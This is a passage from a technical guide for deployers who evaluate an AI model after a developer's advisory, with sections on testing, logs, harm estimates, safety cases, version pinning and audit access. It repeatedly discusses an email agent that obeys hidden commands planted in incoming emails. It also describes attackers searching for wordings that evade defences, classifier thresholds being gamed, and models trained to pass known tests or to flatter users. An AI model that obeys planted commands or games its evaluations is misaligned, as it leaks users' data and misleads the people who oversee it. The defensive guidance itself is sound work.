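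### Errors that different models share

Research on shared errors suggests that a developer's findings can still be useful in other systems. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choice would have produced 33%. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

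The comparison with chance somewhat exaggerates the models' similarity. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even independently developed models would agree more often than chance predicts. A mistake in the answer key would have the same effect, since two models that gave the right answer would both be marked wrong. But a deployer does not need to know whether a shared error comes from the models or from the question, because a kind of input that misleads several companies' models will probably also mislead the same model in two different products.

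Shared errors also affect how developers and deployers measure failures. Many use one language model to grade the answers of another. Kim and colleagues found that a grading model gives too much credit to less accurate models, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was strongest for models from the same company. A failure rate may therefore be too low if a related model graded the answers, and a filter built on a related model may miss the answers it should block.

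A single deployer cannot see some consequences of shared errors. In a simulation of hiring, Kim and colleagues had up to 20 employers rank the same applicants, each with a randomly chosen language model, and interview the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had ranked applicants independently, the figure would have been about 0.3%. An employer that tested its own system would have seen only that it rejected three quarters of applicants, as intended.

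### What to accept and what to measure

A deployer can usually accept that a failure exists in its model if the developer has reproduced it in the same version. A product's prompt or filter may hide the failure, but a later change to either could expose it.

The conditions that trigger a failure usually carry over to a deployer's system too, but their frequency does not. Epic had warned that its second model's scores were unreliable in the first hour of care if the patient had no blood count yet. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed this advice and excluded patients who had already developed sepsis by then. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. Every hospital could use the warning, but had to count its own patients to find out how much it mattered.

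A developer's finding that a change helps or hurts is also fairly dependable in a deployer's system. Epic's second version outperformed the first at all four health systems and at every alert threshold, although both versions' accuracy varied from site to site. By analogy, if a developer finds that a new model version obeys fewer hidden commands, or that a warning in the system prompt helps, most deployers can expect some improvement. Improvement is less certain for deployers who have fine-tuned the model or whose own prompt conflicts with the recommended warning.

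The developer's measured failure rate is safest to reuse when the deployer runs the same version through the same supply route, has not fine-tuned it, and uses prompts, tools, filters and inputs similar to those in the developer's test. A plain chat assistant may meet these conditions, but an agent with access to private data and a dozen tools rarely will. Deployers always need to assess the consequences of a failure in their own systems.

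Measuring a failure's rate locally is most valuable when a plausible error in the developer's figure would change the deployer's decision. In other cases, the deployer can act without a precise local rate. The maker of an email agent that can send invoices to strangers should restrict it even if the true rate is a tenth of the developer's figure. Most companies could tolerate a model that mentions goblins too often, even at ten times the developer's rate.

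## How a deployer evaluates its own use

After reading an advisory about its model, a deployer has to find out whether the failure occurs in its own products, limit the damage while it investigates, and decide whether to keep the affected features running. It should start by searching for every product that uses the model, because a company that begins with careful tests of its main product may leave a forgotten one exposed for weeks.

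### Finding every use of the model

The European standard EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), requires developers and deployers to keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets and how these depend on one another. ETSI, a European standards body, calls deployers "system operators".

A deployer without such an inventory has to search its source code as well as its settings files. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied the changes programmers made in public code repositories when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retired a model. In 94% of cases the programmers had written the model's name directly into the source code, and in 26% they had to change it in three or more files.

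One product may also use several models. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build AI agents and found that 59% of the agents in use or on trial combined more than one model, though only 22 respondents answered that question. The affected model may have a minor role that nobody thinks of as a product, such as filtering another model's answers or scoring them in tests.

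A deployer that bought a product has to ask the supplier which model and version it uses, through which route, and since when. If the supplier doesn't know, the deployer should treat the product as possibly affected. The deployer should also check who receives the developer's notices. Kim points out that an email to the account that created the access key won't reach the deployer if a contractor opened that account. Several programmers in the study learned that a model had been retired only when their requests began to fail.

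### Screening out the uses that are safe

The deployer can then check each use on the list to see whether it runs an affected version, whether the trigger condition can arise, and what effects the model's output could have. This screening is quicker than testing and should remove most uses from the list.

People tend to underestimate how many places a trigger can come from. If a model follows hidden commands in text that strangers write, an email agent is obviously exposed. A calendar assistant and a tool that summarises product reviews are exposed too, because strangers can write meeting invitations and reviews. The drafting assistant also stays on the list for now, since a user may paste in a stranger's email along with their own notes.

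A deployer should remove a use from the list only when someone can state why the trigger cannot occur or cannot do harm, for example because the tool reads only numbers from the deployer's own sensors. A lack of complaints is not enough. The deployer should write the reason down, because it may no longer hold if the tool's makers later connect the tool to something else.

### Interim measures

For the uses that remain, the deployer has to decide what to do before it knows how bad the problem is. The harder the harm is to reverse, the earlier it should act. Sending invoices to a stranger, for example, is harder to undo than a mistake in a letter, which the company can correct.

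The best interim measures remove the model's ability to do the particular harm and leave the rest of the product working. The makers of the email agent could stop it from sending messages to addresses that the company has never written to, while still letting it read, sort and draft. They could instead require a person to approve each such message, but if the agent writes to 20,000 new addresses a month and each approval takes 30 seconds, that is about 170 hours a month, roughly one employee's full-time work. Adding a warning to the system prompt takes almost no effort, but it relies on the same model that has just proved unreliable.

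Some deployers already have restrictions of this kind. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of agents carried out at most ten steps before a person intervened. Teams interviewed for the study described agents that could read live systems but not change them, and agents that inherited their users' access rights. A deployer with such limits may need no further interim measure.

If no partial restriction is enough, the deployer must be able to switch the feature off. ISACA, a professional association for fields such as IT audit and cybersecurity, polled more than 3,400 professionals. According to its *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 56% did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39% did not know whether they had a documented process for doing so. In an early release of the results, ISACA (2026)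 reported that 32% believed they could halt a system within an hour.

Some of those who answered "don't know" probably work at companies whose engineers do know, so the poll may exaggerate the problem. ISACA (2026) also found that only 12% reported a documented shutdown process that their organisation tests regularly, which is harder to explain away. Tamim Ahmed, writing for ISACA, argues that an organisation should be able to say quickly who can halt an AI process, under what conditions and how fast. EN 304 223 requires deployers to create, test and maintain an incident management plan and a recovery plan, but only recommends that they be able to restore a "known good state".

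### Testing the whole system

The deployer needs to test the product as its customers use it, with the real system prompt, data sources, tools and filters. For the email agent, testers can set up a copy of the product with a dummy inbox and send it ordinary-looking emails that contain hidden commands. Pasting the commands straight into the model would skip the software that strips formatting, shortens long messages or adds earlier correspondence. Any of these steps might stop a command from working or make it more effective.

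Testers should judge the result by what happened. If the model writes "I have forwarded the invoices" but no message arrives at the dummy address, nothing has leaked. They should also record separately whether the model tried to send the message, whether the software blocked the attempt, and whether a person caught it. An overall count of leaks would not show which protections had worked, and a later change to the product might remove the only one that did.

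If the product shows no failures, the deployer can check its test by running the developer's own test on the bare model, accessed the same way the product accesses it. If the developer saw failures in 20% of attempts and the deployer sees none in 100, the two are probably not testing the same thing. The deployer may have a different version, or a classifier may be blocking the test before it reaches the model. The deployer can conclude that its product is preventing the harm only if the bare model fails as expected.

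Few deployers seem to have a test set ready for evaluating their own use of a model. Pan and colleagues studied 20 agents in depth, and the teams behind 75% of them worked without a fixed set of tasks and expected answers, relying instead on user feedback, monitoring and trials comparing two versions. In the wider survey, 74% of respondents who described their evaluation methods had people check outputs. In interviews for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), twelve practitioners said they began evaluating a product with informal "vibe checks", and interviewees described standard automated metrics as often "bordering on useless" for complete systems.

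Pan and colleagues warn against reading their percentages as fixed estimates for all deployers, because they recruited partly through their own professional networks and collected their data in 2025. Informal checks are a reasonable way to begin and will expose a failure that happens half the time, but they are poor at finding rare failures. If a product fails in 2% of triggered cases, someone who tests 20 triggering emails has a 67% chance of seeing no failures.

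### How many tests are enough

The formula given earlier for an agent's requests also applies to triggered tests. At a failure rate of *p*, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* independent tests is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a true rate of 2%, 150 tests give a 95% chance of at least one failure. The tests must be triggered because if the deployer used 150 ordinary emails and only one in 200 contained a hidden command, there would be a 47% chance that none of the emails tested for the failure.

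If a deployer runs *n* tests and none fail, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. At that rate, all *n* tests would pass only 5% of the time. A run of 150 tests without a failure therefore puts the rate below about 2%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 tests if none fail, or about 4,700 if one does.

Repeating one test many times does not count as many independent tests. If a deployer wrote 30 emails with hidden commands, ran each 100 times, and all 3,000 runs passed, it would know a great deal about those 30 emails. But as a sample of the hidden commands that people might write, 30 emails support only an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate. Testers should vary the wording, language, length and position of the commands, and use most of their runs on new emails. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured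 Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, also warn that such statistical claims are sensitive to the assumption that conditions stay the same over time.

Attackers deliberately break the assumption that a product will receive inputs like those it was tested on. If one in 10,000 wordings of a hidden command gets past an email agent's defences, a deployer that tests 3,000 random wordings has a 74% chance of finding none that work. It would then conclude that the failure rate is below 0.1%, which is correct for random wordings. But an attacker who automatically tries 30,000 wordings has a 95% chance of finding one that works. Once the attacker sends only that wording, the success rate of their emails rises from 0.01% to nearly 100%, although the product hasn't changed. With a shared model, the attacker may not need access to the product during the search, because anyone with an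 account can practise on the same model.

For failures that somebody may exploit, a deployer should have testers search for wordings that trigger the failure and adapt them to the defences they meet. The useful measure is how much effort the testers needed to succeed the first time. The deployer should also set the agent's permissions on the assumption that an attacker's command will eventually succeed. Random sampling is still sound for failures without an attacker, such as an agent that cancels meetings to free up an hour.

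### Searching the logs

Besides testing for possible failures, a deployer can check its logs, which may show whether any have already happened. EN 304 223 requires deployers to log system and user actions so that they can investigate incidents, and recommends that they analyse those logs for anomalies.

The makers of the email agent could search for messages it sent to a new address within minutes of reading an email from outside the company, then check those outside emails for commands. They can use the developer's list of affected versions and dates to decide how far back to look, if their logs record which version answered each request. A company that deletes the text of emails for privacy reasons can still search the record of what the agent sent and to whom.

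A search of the logs will miss some failures, but a deployer can estimate how many by running the same search on logs from its own tests, where the failures are already known. If the search finds 40 of the 50 failures there, it catches about 80%. If it then finds eight failures in the logs from real use, the deployer can estimate that there were about ten, as long as the real failures resemble the ones in the tests.

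Counting error messages is a poor substitute for checking the model's answers. Kim describes an application for identifying dog breeds that answered "Golden Retriever" every time after its model had been retired. The software turned each error into a default answer, so every request looked like a success.

The logs also show how often the trigger occurs in ordinary use. The deployer needs this frequency to estimate the harm, and no test can measure it.

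### Estimating the harm

The expected number of harmful events in a period is

*N* × *t* × *f* × *u*,

where *t* and *f* are, as before, the share of requests that meet the trigger condition and the failure rate when they do, *N* is the number of requests, and *u* is the share of failures that nobody and nothing catches. The following figures for the two products are invented.

| | Drafting assistant | Email agent |
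|---|---|---|
| Requests a month (*N*) | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Share that meet the trigger condition (*t*) | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Failure rate given the trigger (*f*) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Share not caught (*u*) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Expected harmful events a month | 0.4 | 100 |

The model is equally likely to fail in both products once it encounters a hidden command, but the email agent causes 250 times as many harmful events as the letter-writing assistant. The agent handles ten times as many requests, each request is five times as likely to expose it to a hidden command, and its failures are five times as likely to go uncaught. The assistant's users read its letters before sending them and catch nine out of ten failures.

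The events also differ in kind. The drafting assistant will send out about five spoiled letters a year, and the email agent will leak data 100 times a month. A deployer should write down how much harm one event would do before it compares the totals. An expected five events a year would be intolerable if each were a wrong dose of medicine.

All these inputs are uncertain, so the deployer should check whether the uncertainty affects its decision. Suppose *t*, *f* and *u* could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, though *u* is a share and so cannot exceed 1. The email agent would then cause between about 4 and 1,800 leaks a month. Even four leaks a month would justify action, so its makers can act without refining the estimate. The drafting assistant would produce at most 11 spoiled letters a month, which its makers could probably accept.

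The deployer can check the estimate against its logs. If the estimate predicts 100 leaks a month and a good search of them finds three, at least one of the factors is too high. If attackers can cause the failure, the estimate describes only the present, because both *t* and *f* may rise steeply once somebody publishes a wording that works.

### Deciding and recording the reasons

The deployer must now choose whether to continue as before, restrict the product or stop it, and the estimate helps compare these options. If human approval cut the email agent's share of uncaught failures from 50% to 5%, the company would still expect ten leaks a month. That is far too many, so the company would have to block messages to new addresses. If the agent's whole purpose were to write to new customers, blocking those messages would amount to stopping the product.

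Stopping use of a product can also cause harm. A hospital that switches off a support agent may leave its staff waiting for help with a broken system. The deployer should compare the harm from the failure with the harm from doing without the product, including any harm from what people use instead. For example, employees who lose an approved assistant may paste the same emails into an unapproved one.

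The deployer should record which version of the advisory it relied on, which model version it tested, the numbers it used, who made the decision, and what would cause it to reconsider. For the drafting assistant, a new feature that displays live links would be a reason to reconsider, because a hidden command could then leak data through them. The deployer should also record the uses it screened out. When the developer corrects its advisory, as Anthropic in effect did with its notices in 2025, a deployer with good records can quickly see which of its decisions depended on the part that changed.

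### What the failure does to a safety case

Some deployers will already have a document that explains why their product is safe. One form is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases are common in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four parts: the scope in which the case holds, the safety objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, and the evidence for those arguments. The paper is about developers and catastrophic risks, but the structure also suits a deployer with a single product.

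When a new failure is discovered, the deployer has to find out which claims in the safety case no longer hold. Engineers call this change-impact analysis. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat, Graydon and Bate, 2014) proposes a way to automate part of it. Each piece of evidence has a list of the items used to produce it, with their version numbers. When an item changes, software searches the lists and flags any evidence based on an old version.

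The proposal's example is a system that warns truck drivers when fuel is low. Engineers had analysed version 1.0 of the warning system's design and shown that its parts could not block one another. If somebody then creates version 1.1 by moving a task from one part to another, the proposed software flags the old analysis and the claim that depends on it. Under the proposal, a program could also follow the lists back through several steps to find evidence that depended only indirectly on the changed item.

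A newly discovered failure was already in the model, so the version number has not changed and a search for outdated versions would find nothing. The deployer should treat the advisory as a change to the model and search for all evidence that lists that model. That search will also return evidence the failure does not affect, so a person has to check which claims the failure contradicts.

A simple safety case for the email agent might rest on three claims.

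| Claim | Evidence | After the advisory |
|---|---|---|
| The model ignores commands in incoming emails | Tests of the model | Contradicted |
| The agent can send messages only to existing customers | A review of its permissions | Stands, because the model cannot change its permissions |
| Staff would notice a leak within a day | A drill with one leaked message | Doubtful, because there could now be many leaks at once |

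Whether the product is still safe enough depends on how the argument combined these claims. If each of the first two was meant to be enough on its own, the argument still holds but is weaker, because a hidden command could still send one customer's invoices to another. If the argument depended on both, it has failed, and the deployer should restrict the agent until there is a new argument.

After the developer repairs the model, the deployer needs to evaluate its own use again. Lee and colleagues describe a pattern for showing that a system remains safe after an update. In it, the deployer argues that it followed a controlled update process, that safety tests show no statistically significant decline from the previous version, and that measurements during use stay within limits set in advance. The second argument is weak if there are few tests, because a small number of tests rarely reveals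 a significant decline even when there is one. It would be better to decide beforehand how large a decline is acceptable and then run enough tests to rule out a larger one.

Lee and colleagues also note that a company building on another developer's model may be unable to freeze the system it has assessed, because the model can change without notice. Evidence for the method as a whole is limited. Jaradat, Graydon and Bate had not yet built or tried their automated checks when they proposed them. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that little empirical evidence supports this view. A full safety case is probably worth the effort for a hospital's agent but excessive for a drafting assistant, for which a page of written reasons would be enough.

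### Version pinning and its price

A deployer's evaluation loses value if the model changes afterwards. Version pinning reduces this risk by keeping an application on one dated version of the model. FINOS's *Instability in foundation model behaviour*, an entry in a risk catalogue for the financial industry, warns that a deployer that leaves evaluation entirely to its supplier is also trusting the supplier with the outcome of every version change. A pinned model can still give different answers to the same question, because it generates text partly at random. Pinning also may not cover safety classifiers or serving software.

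If the developer fixes a failure by releasing a new version of the model, a deployer that has pinned an older version is still exposed to the failure until it switches. The deployer then has to choose between switching before it has tested the new version properly and relying on its interim measures for longer.

A deployer that uses a hosted model will eventually have to switch to another model, because requests to the old version fail after its shutdown date. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days. For preview models, OpenAI or Google may give as little as two weeks' notice.

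Many deployers don't replace a retired model before it shuts down. Kim estimates that programmers made 82% of the changes away from retired models after the shutdown, and only 27% of these late changes came within a month of it. When Anthropic gave between 60 and 114 days' notice, 89% of the changes were late. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, an interface for building assistants, only 13% were late.

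An announced shutdown is not fully comparable to an unexpected advisory, because leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting code and programmers may have planned for it. The study also covers public repositories, where some applications may have had no users. Of the late changes that reviewers judged genuine, 40% repaired a product in use, while 45% were planned changes that mentioned no breakage. Even so, a deployer that misses an announced shutdown is unlikely to respond quickly to an unexpected advisory.

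The amount of work needed to switch to a new model depends on the product. For applications that only send prompts, the median change added 6 lines of code. For agents with tools it added 63, and for products built on a fine-tuned model it added nearly 700, since the deployer has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new model. Pan and colleagues found that some teams avoid fine-tuning for this reason.

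### Keeping a fallback

A fallback model lets a deployer leave a faulty version quickly, but few deployers seem to have one ready. In Kim's data, only 3% of the changes were made in code that already sent its requests through a layer designed for swapping models. These changes took less work but were no more likely to be on time, as 70% of them still came after the shutdown. Among programmers who named the model they were moving to, 16% added a second company's model alongside the first.

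A fallback model is useful only if the deployer has tested it in the product. It may share the failure, or it may not work well with a system prompt written for another model. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept older models running alongside newer ones because the upgrade had broken their agents' workflows. The older model gives these teams a tested alternative until the developer retires it.

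Returning to an older version can also cause new errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compares versions of models that judge whether a document answers a search query. When the newer version was a real improvement, reverting to the old one could worsen more individual judgements than the upgrade had. A deployer that has used the new version for months should therefore test the old one again before reverting.

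### Testing again after the repair

Once the developer announces a repair, the deployer has to check that it works in its own product. The earlier sample sizes still apply. If the product used to fail in 2% of triggered tests, 150 clean tests on the repaired version suggest only that the rate has fallen. The deployer needs about 1,500 clean tests to show that it has fallen tenfold, to 0.2%.

The deployer also has to check the rest of its use, because a repair changes behavior beyond the failure itself. For example, the classifier that Anthropic added to Claude Fable 5 flagged harmless coding requests more often. A new model version can change far more than a classifier does.

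In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, item by item. They gave each model the same 900 questions and tasks, 50 times each, changing only the model name. They counted an item as worse only if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on difficult mathematics rose by 7.3 points, but 6% of the problems got worse. On an instruction-following test, the average rose by 1.9 points, but 8.3% of the tasks got worse.

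Xu and Wu chose tests where the models' results varied, so the share may be lower than 8.3% for routine work. They also studied full upgrades, and a narrow repair may disrupt less. But the better average doesn't help a deployer whose most important task is among the 8.3%.

Small differences in format can matter as much as wrong answers. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when the marking ignored superficial differences in format. A program that expects an exact format would fail more often, even though a person reading the answers might not notice any decline.

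Model updates are most likely to break behaviour that the deployer never asked for in writing. In *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), updates made results worse in 22.9% of the cases examined, and performance was almost twice as likely to drop sharply on requirements missing from the prompt as on those it stated. When not told to write text that readers could skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was on average 48% less likely to do so than the May version. A deployer can reduce this risk by writing the behaviour it relies on into both its prompt and its tests.

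The wording of a deployer's prompt also affects how much a model update disrupts the deployer's results. In the study of relevance judgements, moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to version 3.5 made 4.8% of judgements worse with a simple prompt and 11.5% worse with a prompt that used a detailed marking scheme.

One run of each test is not enough to detect such changes. Xu and Wu cite earlier work on smaller open-weight models, in which a single run missed 42% of the items that had changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that had not. But repeated runs cost money, and a deployer may want to test every week. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, tried to reduce the cost of testing an analytics agent at Meta that has tens of thousands of monthly users. By choosing questions based on the agent's earlier answers, they could estimate the overall score to within about one percentage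 point on average with only 200 questions, 38.5% of a full run. But they adopted fixed subsets of mixed difficulty, which were simpler to operate.

This method is good for routine monitoring but less suitable after a repair, because it is designed to estimate the overall score, which can hide tasks that got worse. After a repair, the deployer should run the full set, including the tests for every earlier failure. It can then lift its interim measures one at a time and check the logs after each step. Few deployers appear to test this thoroughly. Only 4.5% of the change descriptions in Kim's study mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, although some programmers may have run one without saying so.

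A deployer can test a new model version before its customers use it only if the developer makes that possible. Under provision 5.4.1-3 of the ETSI standard EN 304 223, developers "should support" deployers in evaluating a changed model and responding to the change. Its two examples are beta tests that give preview access, and versioned APIs, which let deployers choose the version they call. The provision is a recommendation, since ETSI standards use "shall" for requirements.

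The standard is stricter in some related provisions. Developers "shall" provide security updates where possible, notify deployers of them, and tell deployers about security threats the developers cannot resolve. Deployers "shall" re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use, and "shall" tell their own users before they update a model. The standard can therefore require a deployer to evaluate a model while only encouraging the developer to provide the time and access needed. The standard is not itself a law. It covers security, so an update that makes a model flatter its users may fall outside it. A deployer that depends on preview access or a pinned version should get that written into its contract.

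## What deployers cannot see, and what can stand in for it

A deployer that retests its product after a repair learns whether its tests still fail, but usually not what the developer changed. The developer may have retrained the model so that it no longer obeys hidden commands in emails, or it may have added a filter that recognises the commands people have reported. The deployer's tests could pass either way. The difference matters when somebody later writes a command that the filter doesn't recognise.

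### What developers of hosted models withhold

The evidence that would settle such questions stays on the developer's servers.

| Withheld | Question about a failure that stays open |
|---|---|
| Weights | Is the tendency gone, or would a little further training bring it back? |
| Activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a request | Did the model mistake the hidden command for the user's instruction, or recognise it as a stranger's and obey anyway? |
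| Training data and rewards | Did training teach the failure, so that the next version may have it too? |
| Full reasoning | Why did the agent cancel the meeting? |
| Classifier thresholds | Did the model improve, or does a filter now stop the tests, and by how wide a margin? |
| Routing and serving changes | Did the same model and software answer both the tests and the customers? |

Passing tests can mislead a deployer when a classifier's decisions depend on a threshold. Suppose a classifier scores each email from 0 to 1 and blocks those above 0.8. If the deployer's test emails all score 0.82, the classifier blocks them and the product looks repaired, but a slightly different wording might score 0.78 and get through. The developer might also raise the threshold to 0.85 after complaints about blocked harmless emails. The test emails would then get through too, although the model and its version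 name had not changed.

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Anthropic shows customers at most a summary of Claude's reasoning. It also sends them an encrypted copy of the full text, which they return unchanged as a conversation continues. In a blog post, McCanna reports that his Claude Code logs contained only the encrypted copy of the reasoning, for which Anthropic holds the key. He reads the documentation as reserving the full text for customers with an enterprise agreement. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models return summaries. A summary may show that an agent misread a date, but it could easily leave out the one line of reasoning that led the agent to follow a stranger's instructions.

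Changes to the model being served are the hardest for deployers to notice. FINOS warns that suppliers may change a model without telling customers, and that some code-generation models can change several times a day. A deployer's test results may therefore be out of date within a day.

### Is black-box access enough?

A black-box test uses only a system's inputs and outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that outside auditors also need "white-box" access to the weights and activations, with the ability to fine-tune the model, and "outside-the-box" access to code, documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

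They argue that nobody can try every possible input, so black-box testers have to guess which ones might cause trouble, and miss failures that ordinary tests don't provoke. An auditor with the weights can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a forbidden answer, and repeat the calculation until an attack works. These searches often produce gibberish-looking strings that a person would be unlikely to think of. Fine-tuning on a few examples can also bring back abilities that safety training had only suppressed.

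Casper and colleagues found other weaknesses in black-box testing. Testers can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it, and a developer that knows the tests can train the model to pass them without correcting the flaw. Asking the model for its reasons helps little, because the reasons language models give tend not to match how they reached their answers. For the same reason, deployers would probably learn less from full reasoning traces than they hope.

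One of the paper's examples is a model that flatters users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor who tries many prompts and sees no flattery has only weak evidence that the model never does it. If no classifier could predict a user's politics from the model's activations, that would be strong evidence, because the model could hardly be adapting its answers to them. But auditors will rarely find this, since a capable model's activations probably encode what users say about themselves, which shows only that the model could flatter them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and that nobody has worked out how to analyse large models thoroughly.

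*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum needed for an informative audit, and that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. For a hosted model, this is true only of the version, prompt and provider tested, since the same model name can refer to different software on different servers.

A deployer that has received an advisory needs to find out whether one known failure does harm in one product. Unlike an auditor, it doesn't have to search for unknown failures. It can also inspect much of its own product, by reading the system prompt, switching its own filters on and off, and checking the agent's permissions. It can learn more about whether the failure occurs there, how often, and with what damage by testing the whole product than by examining the weights, which contain nothing about its tools or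 customers.

Casper and colleagues' argument does apply when the deployer asks whether a determined attacker could still trigger the failure, or whether a repair has removed its cause. Black-box tests may reveal that the failure remains, but they can't prove it is gone, however many the deployer runs.

How much it matters that deployers can't see inside the model depends on the product. If the email agent's software blocks messages to unknown addresses, its makers can manage without knowing whether the model would still try to send one. The makers of a counselling app have no such barrier against a model that flatters its users, because the harm comes from the text itself. They depend much more on the model behaving well, so they have a stronger claim to evidence from inside it.

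### Why developers keep the internals secret

Anyone who steals a model's weights has the model and can try to remove its safeguards. Casper and colleagues accept that leaks could expose trade secrets and enable misuse. They add that even partial information, such as weights multiplied by activations, may let someone reconstruct parts of a model.

Rivals can also imitate a model without its weights by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. These accusations rest mainly on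 Anthropic's own records, and the company uses them to argue for export controls. Still, full reasoning would be good training material for a rival, which is a plausible reason to show customers only summaries.

Defences against distillation may hinder honest deployers. Anthropic looks for large volumes of repetitive prompts on a narrow subject and for requests that draw out the model's reasoning, and a deployer investigating a failure might send both. The fraudulent accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, fewer than a thorough round of failure tests, although Anthropic also looks for coordination across hundreds of accounts. The company is developing changes to its models and API that would make Claude's answers less useful for distillation. It says it wants to avoid making the service worse for legitimate customers, but deployers will have to judge from the outside whether it succeeds.

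Developers also worry about helping attackers. An attacker who knew a classifier's threshold and could see its scores could tell how close an attempt came to getting through. Access to one model's internals can also help someone attack another. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed on an open-source model and then reused.

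Privacy is another constraint, because the best examples of a failure may be in other customers' conversations. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Pratt and Tanjaya found that app makers hold much of the data on how people use models but may be unable to share it because of privacy restrictions and competition. They also note that disclosure could bring legal or market scrutiny, a less admirable reason for secrecy.

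These are good reasons to protect weights, raw reasoning and other people's conversations, but not to withhold everything. A thief gains nothing from knowing when the serving software changed. A developer could also tell deployers whether a repair changed the weights, a classifier or the software without revealing their contents. An attacker would learn whether the repair was only a filter, but could probably discover that by experiment.

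### Looking for the cause from outside

A deployer can get partial evidence of whether a repair fixed the cause of a failure by testing inputs the developer has never seen. Suppose a model obeyed 20% of hidden commands before the repair, and afterward obeys none of the 200 in the developer's published test. The deployer then writes 200 new commands in other languages and formats, and the model obeys 24 of them (12%). The repair evidently works on the published wordings but does not remove the underlying weakness.

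If the model also obeys none of the new commands, the repair is broader, but the cause may remain. The deployer should keep its new commands private so that nobody can train a model to pass that test.

### Asking the developer to run the tests

A developer could learn more by running the deployer's own prompts. The deployer would send its system prompt, tool descriptions and test emails. The developer would run them on the old and new versions, with the classifiers on and off, and return the failure rates. Suppose that without classifiers the old version fails 20% of the time and the new one 19%, and that with classifiers the new one fails 0.1% of the time. The model itself has then hardly changed, and the deployer should assume that the weakness is still there and that the classifiers are blocking most of the failures.

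Casper and colleagues describe a design that could make such tests routine. Outsiders receive mock versions of the model and its data, use them to develop tests, and submit the tests to be run on the real model. They treat designing an interface that is flexible, comprehensive and secure as an open research problem.

The deployer would have to share prompts that may be confidential and trust a developer with an interest in good results. But the deployer can check part of the answer, because the rate the developer reports with classifiers on should match the rate in the deployer's own tests.

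The encrypted reasoning might help a deployer investigate a single incident. If an agent leaked an invoice and its deployer had kept copies of the encrypted reasoning from that hour, the deployer could ask Anthropic to read them and describe what they contained. If Anthropic agreed, the deployer might learn whether the agent had followed a stranger's command or misunderstood its user.

### Outside evaluators and attested summaries

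An outside evaluator can examine a model's internals under a confidentiality agreement and publish its conclusions without revealing confidential details. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes such audits for the leading developers, with access to model internals, training processes, company records and staff. It defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which it calls the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

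Other industries already let outsiders examine sensitive material. As Casper and colleagues note, the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities, and financial auditors work under confidentiality clauses and rules against conflicts of interest. An AI evaluator could work at the developer's offices, so the weights would never leave the building.

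A deployer may still not get the answer they need from a general audit. It could have ended months before the failure came to light, and it wouldn't cover the deployer's prompts and tools. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want reviews after serious incidents, and audit findings that lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. They write that, at present, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. For example, when the US government's testing body examined the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic announced the body's favourable opinion.

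The Frontier Model Forum (2025) rightly maintains that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but can't replace it, because the developer's staff know their systems best. But internal work can't replace an outside assessment either, especially for a deployer that doubts the developer's account.

Most deployers need only a short version of the evaluator's findings. This could be an attested summary, a signed statement that gives the model version, the date, what the repair changed, which tests the evaluator ran and how often the model still failed. The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement can still be wrong. For material too sensitive to share, Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could write the summary. An evaluator should be careful about using a model from the same developer as the one tested, since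 related models tend to make the same mistakes.

### Early access to changed versions

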